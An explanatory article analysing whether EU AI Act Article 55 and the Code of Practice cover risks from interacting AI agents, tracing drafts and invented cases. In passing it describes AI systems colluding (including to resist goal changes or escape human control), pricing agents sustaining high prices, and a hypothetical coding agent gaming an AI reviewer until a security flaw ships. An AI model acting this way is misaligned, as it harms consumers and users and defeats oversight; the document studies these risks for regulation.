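# Do the EU AI Act's systemic-risk obligations cover risks from interacting AI agents?

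## What the Act regulates and what an interaction risk is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules cover AI products, but some cover the general-purpose models inside those products, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale harms that stem from what the models can do. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how companies can do this.

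Lawmakers finalized the Act before AI agents were widely used, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article on how the Act applies to agents. An AI agent is an AI product that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders or messaging other software, with limited human direction. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and some harms arise only from that contact, even though each agent behaves acceptably on its own. An interaction risk is the risk of such a harm. Whether the systemic-risk obligations cover interaction risks depends first on what the Act applies those obligations to.

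### Models, systems and agents

The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different products. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions or content, that can influence its surroundings. In practice, the system is the usable product, which combines a model with an interface, instructions and often tools. ChatGPT, for example, is the system through which most people use OpenAI's GPT models.

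Chapter V of the Act governs general-purpose models. Chapter III governs systems, and its demanding requirements apply only to "high-risk" ones. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that books travel and pays invoices may well fall outside both categories. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would make it harder to avoid high-risk classification. A company that sells a system for general use would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough.

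Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm builds a customer-service agent on an OpenAI model and an insurer uses it, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the insurer is the deployer.

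One company can hold several roles. When a developer builds its own model into a product it offers to the public, the model also counts as placed on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An exception for certain purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its public help desk, the European Commission says that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and qualifies as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for AI systems can therefore both apply to the same agent. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2025), in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*, reported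 that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify how the Act applies to agents, citing interactions between systems among the risks.

Supervision is also divided between models and systems. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, refined the Office's powers over systems. The Office now has exclusive competence over a system when the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. National authorities still supervise most other agents. If OpenAI's own agent negotiates with an agent that a small firm built on OpenAI's model, the two agents can have different supervisors even though both run on the same model.

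Gardhouse and colleagues see a practical weakness in this chain of roles. Model providers have most of the expertise, but system providers and deployers know where and how an agent operates. No model provider can fully anticipate risks that appear only once an agent has particular tools and a particular environment. Interaction risks are even harder to anticipate because that environment includes somebody else's agent.

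### Systemic risk and the four duties

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies from the model's developer to its users, for example through the many products that run the model. Much of the legal dispute over interacting agents concerns the word "specific".

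A model can enter the regulated class in two ways under Article 51. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include autonomy and access to tools, which the Commission writes can be decisive, so a model's suitability for agents can help bring it into the class. A provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of Articles 51 and 52, the Commission must also publish a list of the models concerned and can amend the criteria as technology develops.

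The number of companies this covers is uncertain. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. A higher threshold would keep the obligations focused on the most advanced models, but it would also exclude more of the models that run everyday agents.

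For a model inside the class, *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act gives the provider four duties:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model could pose across the Union, and the sources of those risks, whether they arise from its development, its release or its use.
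- It must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright rules that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. A company does not become subject to these duties merely by building an agent on someone else's model.

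### The Code of Practice and its legal force

Article 55 leaves open what a proper assessment of systemic risk looks like, and the Code provides the detail. Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security concerns Article 55, so "the Code" below means that chapter. A company that signs it (a "signatory") commits to write a safety framework and then, before placing a model on the market, to identify the systemic risks stemming from the model, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable and mitigate them if they are not. It reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

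The Code's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, also distinguish models from systems. According to recital (b) of the European Commission's text, the chapter is relevant only for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But under the same recital, signatories assessing a model should also consider the system architecture and other software it may be integrated into, as far as they can reasonably foresee this.

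Following the Code does not appear to give a company a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that it complies with the Act. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it attaches the presumption to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests from standardisation bodies. According to Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) and Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code does bring the presumption. A recital is not binding by itself, but this one agrees with the article, and together they outweigh the commentary.

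Signatories do gain a simpler relationship with their supervisor. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and enforcement focused on whether they follow the Code. Following the Code is good, but not conclusive, evidence of compliance. In principle, the AI Office could still find that a provider had followed the Code but fallen short of Article 55.

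The European Commission states that the Code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones. So a passage in the Code about interacting agents may show how its drafters and the Commission understand Article 55, but it cannot add a duty to Article 55.

### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

Euronews (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. According to the Commission, providers without a model in the regulated class may also sign that chapter, so a signature does not show that a company has such a model.

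Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer appeared among the first signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list of September 2026. Whether or not it has signed, any provider that places a model on the EU market must meet the Article 55 obligations if the model is in the systemic-risk class, wherever the company is based. A provider that relies on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This matters for any harm that arises between different makers' agents, because one maker may have assessed its model under the Code and the other by its own method.

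### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission's policy was to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

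Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and request that the provider mitigate a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its obligations or failing to comply with such a request.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Chapter III's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product-safety law. So for more than a year, a supervisor concerned about agents can enforce Article 55 against model providers while the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

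### How agents fail together

The fullest catalogue of interaction risks is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. It sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals coincide.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to align their behaviour to reach it. Drivers who meet an ambulance all want to let it through, but they block it if some pull over to the left and others to the right. The researchers simulated this with two language models, one trained on American road conventions and the other on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without the special training. Each convention works among drivers who share it, so testing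 either model alone would not have revealed the problem.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any case in which agents with different but partly compatible goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If a few thousand assistants did this, reservations would become useless for everyone, including the assistants' own users. Hammond and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which groups of language models managed a shared fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. The best models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

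Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and harmful to a third party. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, according to research cited by Hammond and colleagues. This strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices high. AI collusion in this sense requires neither an agreement nor an intention, so it can occur even if nobody told the software to fix prices.

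Of the three failures, the researchers expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want and greater skill can make the failures worse.

Some harms from many agents are not interaction risks. If a thousand copies of a model all give the same wrong advice on the dose of a drug, the harm is widespread, but each copy would have given that advice alone. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. Other harms depend on interaction but have little to do with the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues place the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a steep fall and quick recovery in American share prices, under network effects and destabilising dynamics.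 In such cases, small changes spread through connected agents that keep reacting to one another.

### Three cases

The following cases are invented. They differ in who, if anyone, owes Article 55 duties for the models involved.

In Case 1, many copies of one provider's systemic-risk model, working for different customers, cause harm together. Several hundred hospitals and pharmacy chains across the EU use the model to run their purchasing agents. When a common antibiotic becomes scarce, each agent orders a little early and a little more than usual, as its customer would want. The agents also watch wholesalers' stock levels, so each agent's orders look to the others like a worsening shortage, and they order again. By the next day, some hospitals hold months of supply and others have none.

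In Case 2, two providers' models cause harm in combination, though each is acceptable alone. Both are in the class and passed their providers' tests. A company uses a coding agent built on the first model to write changes to software that banks and hospitals across Europe depend on, and a reviewing agent built on the second to approve them. When a change is rejected, the coding agent revises it until the reviewer accepts it, which would be sensible with a careful human reviewer. The reviewing agent gives some weight to a clear explanation, a sensible practice when the author is not adapting to its preferences. Over many rounds, the explanations improve faster than the code, and a serious security flaw goes out to every user.

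In Case 3, narrow agents supplied by many firms set off a cascade of bank withdrawals. Thousands of businesses use agents that move spare cash to whichever bank offers the best terms. Dozens of software companies supply these agents, each using a small model below the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission has designated none of the models. When one mid-sized bank cuts its interest rate, some agents withdraw their customers' money at once. Others follow a rule to leave any bank with unusual outflows, and their withdrawals trigger more until the bank runs short of cash. The agents then start withdrawing from a similar bank.

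## How interaction risks entered the Code: consultation and drafts

The Code names collusion, miscoordination and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, and it suggests techniques for keeping groups of agents safe. But it does not include interaction between AI systems among the risks that every signatory must assess. The drafters settled on this approach between November 2024 and July 2025, over three public drafts and a final text.

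### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting, partly because they had no financial interests. They chaired four working groups. One handled transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald's group covered the assessment of systemic risks, Yoshua Bengio's covered technical mitigations, and Marietje Schaake's covered governance.

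A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, and drafting began in October. In November, the chairs and vice-chairs presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. Surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses. The Code was due by 2 May 2025, but the final text did not appear until 10 July.

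Hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society took part. They could comment in writing and join working-group discussions, but model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. For the last round, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states. The chairs planned additional workshops for civil-society organisations and companies that build on the models.

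### Interaction as a source of risk

Under Article 56 of the Act, codes of practice should identify the type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. All four versions of the Code therefore distinguish between a risk and its source. In the final text, a systemic risk source is a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with other factors. In Case 1, where hospitals' purchasing agents react to one another's orders, the risk is that patients go without antibiotics, and the interaction between the agents is a source of that risk.

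This distinction affects what a signatory has to do. Each version lists a few systemic risks that signatories must always assess, called "specified systemic risks" in the final text. A source does not automatically trigger an assessment, but it helps a signatory find further risks or understand the ones it has already found.

The table shows how each version treats interaction between AI systems.

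| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion with other AI | Source | Source | Source | Source |
| Miscoordination or conflict with other AI | Not listed | Source | Source | Source |
| Interactions with other AI | Not listed | Source | Source | Source |
| Access to other AI as a tool | Source | Source | Source | Source |
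| Number of risks every signatory must assess | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction risk among them | No | No | No | No |

The first draft had only one entry on how AI systems behave towards one another: "'Colluding' with other AI models/systems to do so". It appeared under "dangerous model propensities", which are a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The entry directly followed one on power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, so "to do so" apparently referred to those behaviours. The drafters seem to have had in mind models that help one another escape human control, rather than pricing agents that keep prices high.

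The same draft counted other models among the tools a model might use. This is a narrower idea, because a model calls on a tool for its own task. Two agents that work for different customers and react to each other are not tools in that sense.

In December, the drafters removed the words "to do so", which made collusion a source of risk whatever its purpose. They also added "Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" to the list of propensities. They added "Interactions with other AI models or systems" to a separate list of circumstances in which a model operates, such as its access to tools and its number of users.

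The entry on interactions is the broadest of the three. Collusion, miscoordination and conflict are listed as model tendencies. Interactions are a circumstance, so they can be a source of risk even if the model has no harmful tendency. Case 1 fits this description because none of its purchasing agents behaves badly on its own.

The drafters did not explain either addition. Their note on the taxonomy changes mentions new criteria for identifying risks, greater flexibility to add risks and sources, and a clarification that capabilities are not risks in themselves. It does not mention miscoordination, conflict or interactions.

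### From analysing risks to identifying them

The drafters also changed the stage at which sources matter. In the second draft, sources were part of the analysis of risks that a signatory had already identified. One passage of that draft committed signatories to considering the listed sources, but the measure describing the analysis said only that they "may" do so.

From March 2025, identifying systemic risks included considering their sources. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), describes three steps. A signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, based on five broad types, such as risks to public health or to society as a whole. It then analyses the characteristics of those risks, including their sources. Finally, it uses that analysis to decide which are systemic risks stemming from the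 model.

Under the second draft, a signatory that had never identified a risk to the supply of medicines would have had little reason to think about interacting purchasing agents. Under the final text, it should consider sources of risk such as interaction before it decides which risks to assess, which gives some support to the view that the obligations already cover interaction risks. But the process still starts with types of harm, so a signatory must think of a medicine shortage before it has reason under the Code to ask whether interacting agents could cause one.

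The Code's account of the nature of systemic risks changed in the other direction. In the first draft, the possible drivers of a risk included an autonomous AI agent and "none", for cases with no clear actor. The draft also mentioned feedback loops as a way events might unfold. Both points suit interaction risks, where it is often hard to name one responsible system, but neither appears in the later lists of characteristics. The final text keeps "compounding or cascading", meaning that a risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, but treats it as a contributing characteristic. The essential characteristics are those in the Act's definition, including that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

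### Safe ecosystems of agents

Samwald and colleagues' examples of safety mitigations also include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways of identifying models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Neither 2024 draft included these techniques in its list of safety mitigations.

The second draft contained a related idea. Its measure on monitoring models after release encouraged signatories to invest in ways of tracking individual agents built from their models, such as digital signatures, while protecting users' privacy. That would help a provider track its own agents. The final wording goes further because it refers to an ecosystem, which includes other companies' agents, and to communication protocols, which are useful only if both sides adopt them.

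Such techniques could help in Case 2. A monitoring tool that recorded both sides of the exchange between the coding agent and the reviewing agent could reveal that the explanations were changing far more than the code. Either provider might miss this pattern when testing only its own model.

Still, the phrase is only one of eight examples. Signatories must choose mitigations appropriate to the risks they have identified, and may choose ones not listed. The example gives a signatory no reason to build anything if it never identifies an interaction risk.

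All three drafts also said that models used in agentic AI systems might eventually need additional, specific measures, but the final text doesn't include any.

### Why the list of mandatory risks became shorter

The first draft listed six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In December, the drafters folded the automation of AI research into a broader risk called "loss of human oversight". In March, they restored the name "loss of control" and removed discrimination. The final Code lists the remaining four risks.

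The drafters never explained why this list left out interaction risks, but some of their criteria would have counted against including them. The second draft gave three practical considerations for choosing risks: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether providers can meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work shows that at least some aspects of it can be assessed. Interaction risks are difficult for providers to assess meaningfully. In Case 2, neither provider controls the other's model or knows how the other will change it.

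The drafters dropped these practical considerations in March, explaining that such considerations might change and could depend on each signatory's circumstances. In the third draft, they gave more weight to the legal definition instead, and wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the Act, or laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, would address them better.

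The same reasoning could apply to interaction risks. Pricing algorithms far simpler than today's most advanced models appear to have kept petrol prices high in Germany. A drafter could therefore conclude that algorithmic collusion is not specific to high-impact capabilities and that competition law is the better remedy. Nothing in the drafters' notes shows that they considered this argument.

The drafters also did not have sole control over the list. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office noted that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and suggested that the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines. The final text kept the list in an appendix, with an instruction to interpret the appendix in light of the Act's definitions where there is doubt.

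### The objection from rights groups and the concerns of industry

Critics such as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objected that the taxonomy favoured theoretical safety risks over harms to rights for which there was already evidence. This objection gained force in March 2025, when the removal of discrimination left the mandatory list with no risk that directly concerned it.

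CDT's objection also challenges the case for listing interaction risks. If evidence of actual harm were the test, discrimination would belong on the list ahead of most interaction risks, which researchers have largely demonstrated in simulations. The German petrol stations are an exception, since the higher margins came from a real market. But the pricing software there was not a general-purpose model, so even this case is weak evidence about the models that Article 55 covers.

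Discrimination also kept a stronger position in the Code than interaction between AI systems did. The final text includes non-discrimination in the examples of risks that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their initial list, while interaction appears only in the lists of sources of risk.

These examples include some of the harms that interacting agents could cause. The third draft mentioned risks to financial stability, and the final text mentions risks to economic security. Either would fit the bank withdrawals in Case 3, but that does not make anyone responsible for assessing the risk of such withdrawals, because no company in Case 3 provides a model with systemic risk.

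Industry's influence on the list is harder to establish. In their March notes, the drafters wrote that many stakeholders, especially providers, had complained that one set of assessments would create too much paperwork without making models correspondingly safer, so they simplified those assessments. They explained the shorter list of risks by citing the legal definition and other laws, and did not mention requests from providers.

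### What multi-agent researchers asked for

The Code names miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the same three failures that Hammond and colleagues name in their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Collusion was already in the Code's draft of November 2024, and miscoordination and conflict were in the December draft. The report came out in February 2025, so the dates do not support the idea that the drafters took the three failures from it.

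The researchers' ideas may still have reached the drafters before publication, through the consultation, the working groups or earlier academic work. In their notes on the taxonomy, the drafters do not credit the three terms to any submission or publication, so the origin of the terms is unclear.

The report's publication also had little visible effect on the lists of sources. It appeared after the January deadline for comments on the second draft and before the third draft, but the entries on collusion, miscoordination, conflict and interactions stayed almost identical through to the final text. It is more plausible that the report influenced the mitigation on safe ecosystems of agents, which entered the Code after December 2024. Hammond and colleagues also recommend secure protocols for dealings between agents. The timing is consistent with influence but does not prove it.

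Hammond and colleagues ask for considerably more than the Code provides. They want evaluators to test how well models cooperate, and whether dangerous abilities appear or grow when models act together. They also call for open-ended simulations of many agents, and for research into how well such tests predict what happens in real use. They want lawyers and policymakers to work out who is responsible for a harm that no single system caused, and suggest learning from fields that already regulate many interacting automated systems, such as financial markets.

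The drafts were more limited on testing. The first draft called for evaluations of a model inside an AI system representative of likely future uses, and inside one that would reveal the model's greatest potential for systemic risk. The second draft also referred to evaluating a model as part of "an AI system". These measures reflect the fact that a model behaves differently once it has tools and instructions, but they do not call for providers to test how several independent agents interact.

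The Cooperative AI Foundation has continued to argue its case in Europe, including in an article for Tech Policy Press and a 2026 memo with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It has also criticised the Code's approach to incident reporting. Separately, an expert workshop in Brussels led to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

Such requests could still affect a later version of the Code. In an appendix to the third draft, the chairs recommended reviewing the Code every two years, with a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten imminent, large-scale and irreversible harm. In a regular review, the drafters could move interaction from the list of risk sources to the list of specified risks. They would first have to decide whether such a risk meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the Code cannot extend Article 55.

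## The case that the obligations already cover interaction risks

The Code cannot extend Article 55, so the case for coverage has to start with the article itself. Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The duty covers risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Nothing in this wording excludes a risk because it takes more than one AI agent to cause it.

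### What Article 55 requires

The article does not specify whose use of a model counts. The Code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", which is the natural reading of the article too. In Case 1, the shortage comes from the hospitals' and pharmacy chains' use of the model, so the provider cannot dismiss the risk by pointing out that its customers placed the orders.

The words "including their sources" matter more because they require a provider to address whatever gives rise to a systemic risk, as well as the resulting harm. In Case 1, the provider would have to address both the danger to patients and the way the purchasing agents react to one another's orders. Lawmakers did not limit the duty to sources inside the model or to harms that one model causes alone.

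The article also refers to "possible" risks that "may" stem from a model, so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before assessing a risk. This matters for interaction risks because most of the evidence for them so far comes from simulations.

The Act's recitals also support this reading. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, lists disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health as examples of systemic risks. It says such risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle and depend partly on how autonomous the model is. The end of the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions a "chain reaction" that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community. Case 1 is a chain reaction in medicine purchasing. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers also say that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic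 risks through their reach, their scalability or the software around them. On that view, how people use a model can matter as much as its capabilities.

But the duty covers only risks that are systemic in the Act's sense. Opponents of this reading argue that interaction risks are not systemic because they are not specific to high-impact capabilities. The case for coverage depends on the assumption that at least some interaction risks are systemic.

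### The four layers of Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the Code contains the material that a signatory uses to identify systemic risks. It has four layers.

| Layer | Contents | What fits Case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk (1.1) | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Public health, because patients go without antibiotics |
| Nature of the risk (1.2) | Three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition, and six contributing ones | Speed, chain reactions, and growth with the model's reach |
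| Sources (1.3) | Model capabilities, model propensities, and the circumstances in which a model operates | Interactions with other AI systems, autonomy, number of business users |
| Specified systemic risks (1.4) | The four risks that every signatory must assess | None directly |

The four entries on other AI systems are all listed as sources of systemic risk. Appendix 1.3.2 lists collusion (point 9) and miscoordination or conflict (point 10), and Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to other AI systems as tools (point 1) and interactions with them (point 12).

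In Samwald and colleagues' glossary, "model" normally means a model with systemic risk, but "AI model" includes all other models too. "Interactions with other AI models" therefore covers a frontier model's interactions with a small model outside the regulated class. In Case 2, the provider of the coding agent's model would have the same reason to consider the interaction even if the reviewing agent ran on a small model from an unregulated firm.

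Copies of the same model also count as "other" AI systems, because each hospital's purchasing agent is a separate system. The Code's requirement to assess a model generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including widely used ones, so the provider in Case 1 cannot treat each customer's version as a separate and harmless model.

It is less certain that indirect effects count as "interactions", which the glossary does not define. The purchasing agents never exchange messages and affect one another only through wholesalers' stock levels. It seems too narrow to exclude such effects on the ground that the agents interact with a market and not with other AI, as a reader could. Hammond and colleagues count the Flash Crash of 2010 among multi-agent risks, although the trading programs in that crash also affected one another through a market.

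Several contributing characteristics in the layer on the nature of risks describe interaction risks well. One is high velocity, meaning that a risk can materialise quickly and potentially outpace mitigations. In Case 1, some hospitals run out of the antibiotic within a day. Another characteristic is that a risk can set off chain reactions, as each early order does in this case. The risk also grows with the model's reach. Ten purchasing agents would hardly affect a wholesaler's stock, but several hundred do. These characteristics help to show that a risk is systemic, but they cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic.

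### Case 1: identifying the risk

Suppose the provider in Case 1 has signed the Code and is about to place its model on the market. Under Measure 2.1, it must list risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It must work from the five types of risk and draw on Samwald and colleagues' examples, which include risks to critical sectors and to economic security. It must also consider what it knows about the model and similar models, including near misses, and information not tied to any particular model, such as market analyses and records of past incidents.

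The provider has some freedom in how narrowly it describes each risk. Interacting purchasing agents are an obvious possible cause of "disruption of the supply of medicines", but a provider that writes "harm to public health" and thinks only of bad medical advice may never consider them. The provider can also choose its research methods, since the Code lists literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts only as examples.

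Providers that sign the Code of Practice must take into account relevant information that the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel of independent experts sends them or publishes. If the AI Office warned that AI purchasing agents can worsen shortages, every signatory would have to consider this when compiling its list of possible systemic risks. The Office could therefore bring interaction risks into providers' assessments without waiting for the Code to be revised.

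The provider must then analyse the relevant characteristics of each risk on its list, "such as" its nature and sources. Article 55 itself mentions sources, so a provider has little room to argue that "such as" lets it analyse other characteristics instead. A provider that has listed a medicine shortage should therefore check whether interactions between agents could cause one. It would find that its model can place orders without supervision, that many businesses use it for purchasing, and that their agents respond to the same stock levels.

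The provider then makes the initial judgement of whether the shortage is a systemic risk stemming from its model. But the Model Report must describe how the provider identified risks and what it assumed about the model's use, so the AI Office can see whether the provider considered interaction between agents.

For each systemic risk it identifies, the provider must also develop "appropriate" scenarios under Measure 2.2. It chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them, but the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A drug shortage across the EU would take many agents ordering at once, not one agent buying the wrong drug for one hospital, so a provider that took the shortage seriously would need a scenario with many agents.

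### Case 1: testing and monitoring

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. They must include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. The provider chooses the methods, and Samwald and colleagues give simulations as one example. A simulated medicines market would be an obvious choice here.

Appendix 3.2 adds a firmer requirement that evaluations match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, for example by giving the model equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). The provider must take into account the products it plans or considers for the model, as well as known uses of similar models unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model. If hospitals use its previous model for purchasing, the provider should test the new one as a purchasing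 agent with access to an ordering system.

It is less clear whether the provider should test that agent alongside other purchasing agents. The Code gives tools and scaffolding as examples of context, and both belong to a single agent. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the Code's focus explicitly includes coordination failures and collusion, but they illustrate the testing requirement with only one model acting as an agent, taking sequences of actions and pursuing a goal over time.

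The better argument for testing agents together comes from the requirement of "external validity", which means that test results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testing a purchasing agent with a simulated wholesaler whose stock never changes would be a poor guide to its behavior in a real shortage, where it would be responding to other agents' orders. However, a provider may show external validity by documenting how its test differs from the real world. It could therefore run the simpler test and acknowledge the gap, but it would have to allow for the resulting uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

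Measure 3.5 requires the provider to monitor the released model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) or effects. If the provider has its own products that run on the model, it must monitor the model in them. For its customers' products, it must consider the Code's list of methods but can choose among them. The list includes frequent dialogue with affected groups and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

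The provider in Case 1 has an advantage over everyone else in monitoring. If the purchasing agents reach the model through the provider's servers, the provider could notice that hundreds of customers' agents are ordering the same antibiotic on the same afternoon. A hospital sees only its own orders, and a wholesaler sees many orders but may not know that the same model produced them. The provider loses most of this advantage if customers run downloaded copies of the model on their own computers.

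### Case 1: accepting, mitigating and reassessing

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. These are normally "tiers", which Samwald and colleagues define mainly by a model's capabilities. Tiers do not suit Case 1 well, because the danger depends more on how many agents are buying than on how capable each one is. However, for any risk other than the four specified ones, the Code lets a provider use other appropriate criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider could, for instance, set a limit on the estimated probability of a shortage in more than one country.

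The estimate can be rough, since a rating such as "moderate" is formally sufficient. But the provider must justify its criteria and include a safety margin that accounts for changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk. In Case 1, the margin would need to allow for more hospitals adopting purchasing agents after the assessment.

If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to mitigate it, restrict or withhold the model where necessary, and then repeat the assessment.

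The provider may choose the mitigations, as long as they are appropriate and work well enough to make the risk acceptable. Point 7 of Measure 5.1 lists one option, techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. A shared form of identification could show wholesalers that a sudden rise in demand comes from agents running on one model. A communication protocol could let each agent state separately what its hospital needs this week and what the hospital wants in reserve. The provider might prefer something simpler, such as training the model not to increase an order merely because stock is falling.

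The hospitals would find it hard to coordinate that simpler fix on their own. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that addressing some risks in the model is more efficient than having every developer build overlapping safeguards. They mean risks such as agents revealing sensitive training data, but the argument also fits Case 1, because one change to the model would reach every purchasing agent. It fits Case 2 less well because neither provider can change the other's model.

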